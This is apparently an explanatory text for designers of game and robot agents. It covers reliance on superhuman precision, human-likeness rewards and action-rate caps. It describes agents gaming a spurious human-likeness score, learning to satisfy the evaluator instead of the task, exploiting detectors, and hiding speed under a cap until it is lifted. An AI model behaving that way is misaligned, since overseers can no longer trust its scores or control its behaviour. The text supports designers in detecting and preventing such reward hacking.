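A designer can test whether an agent relies on precision that people don't have by adding human-sized aiming errors to its orders. A large fall in its win rate means that it does. The test requires data on how accurately people aim under pressure, and the agent needs some further training with the errors because it has never had to allow for them. The designer should repeat the test for other advantages, such as perfect memory and attention to several battles at once. Each repeat takes more training and testing, and no list of advantages is certain to be complete. If the designer then limits precision as well, the agent may come to rely more on another advantage.

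### A human-likeness score as the target

A designer might reward an agent for a high human-likeness score. Such a score usually measures some features that matter and some that only happen to accompany them. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents a reward of this kind as

r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is the quality that the designer wants, s is a spurious feature and α is the weight on the real quality. Suppose q and s both range from 0 to 1, and α is 0.7. An agent learns never to turn its camera, which raises s from 0 to 1 because the score penalises jerky turns. People find this odd, so q falls by 0.2. The score still rises by 0.3 − 0.14 = 0.16, although the agent looks less human.

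More training on the wrong target can make the problem worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes evidence that models trained on harmless-looking shortcuts can learn a more general strategy of satisfying the evaluator instead of doing the task.

Automatic detectors don't fully solve the problem. Pan and colleagues built several that compared an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent and flagged large differences. On at least one task, each detector was little better than chance at separating good policies from bad ones. Pan and colleagues also warn, as Devlin's team does, that agents trained against a detector will exploit its weaknesses.

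The best check is a measure that isn't used in training, like SpecBench's hidden tests. For human-likeness, this usually means showing new recordings to new judges. If judges pick out the agent 60% of the time instead of the 50% expected from guessing, the designer needs about 200 independent judgements for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Judges are expensive. If the designer uses their ratings to choose between versions, a new group has to confirm the result.

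### A limit lifted after training

A designer may cap an agent's action rate during training and then remove the cap, hoping the agent has learned to act at human speed. Whether it has depends on how the cap worked. Suppose a policy sends 20 orders a second and the game accepts only the first four. If the other 16 are repeats, discarding them does no harm, so training does little to reduce them. The agent then acts five times as fast as soon as the cap is removed.

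A penalty for each action is different because it trains the policy to act less often. When the penalty ends, the agent will probably keep its slower pace at first. But if training continues without the penalty, fast control becomes worthwhile again and the agent may return to it.

The simplest check is to count how many orders the cap still blocks at the end of training. A high count means the cap is controlling the agent's speed because the policy hasn't learned to. A low count is less conclusive because the policy may use memory of its recent actions to stay just below the cap, then speed up when the cap is removed.

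The designer should therefore also test the agent without the limit before releasing it, and again after any further training. This roughly doubles the number of test games. A robot should be tested in simulation first, because sudden fast movements could damage the machine or injure someone, but a simulation may miss problems that appear only on real hardware. If human speed is a condition of fair play, it is safer to keep the limit permanently and accept any loss in performance.
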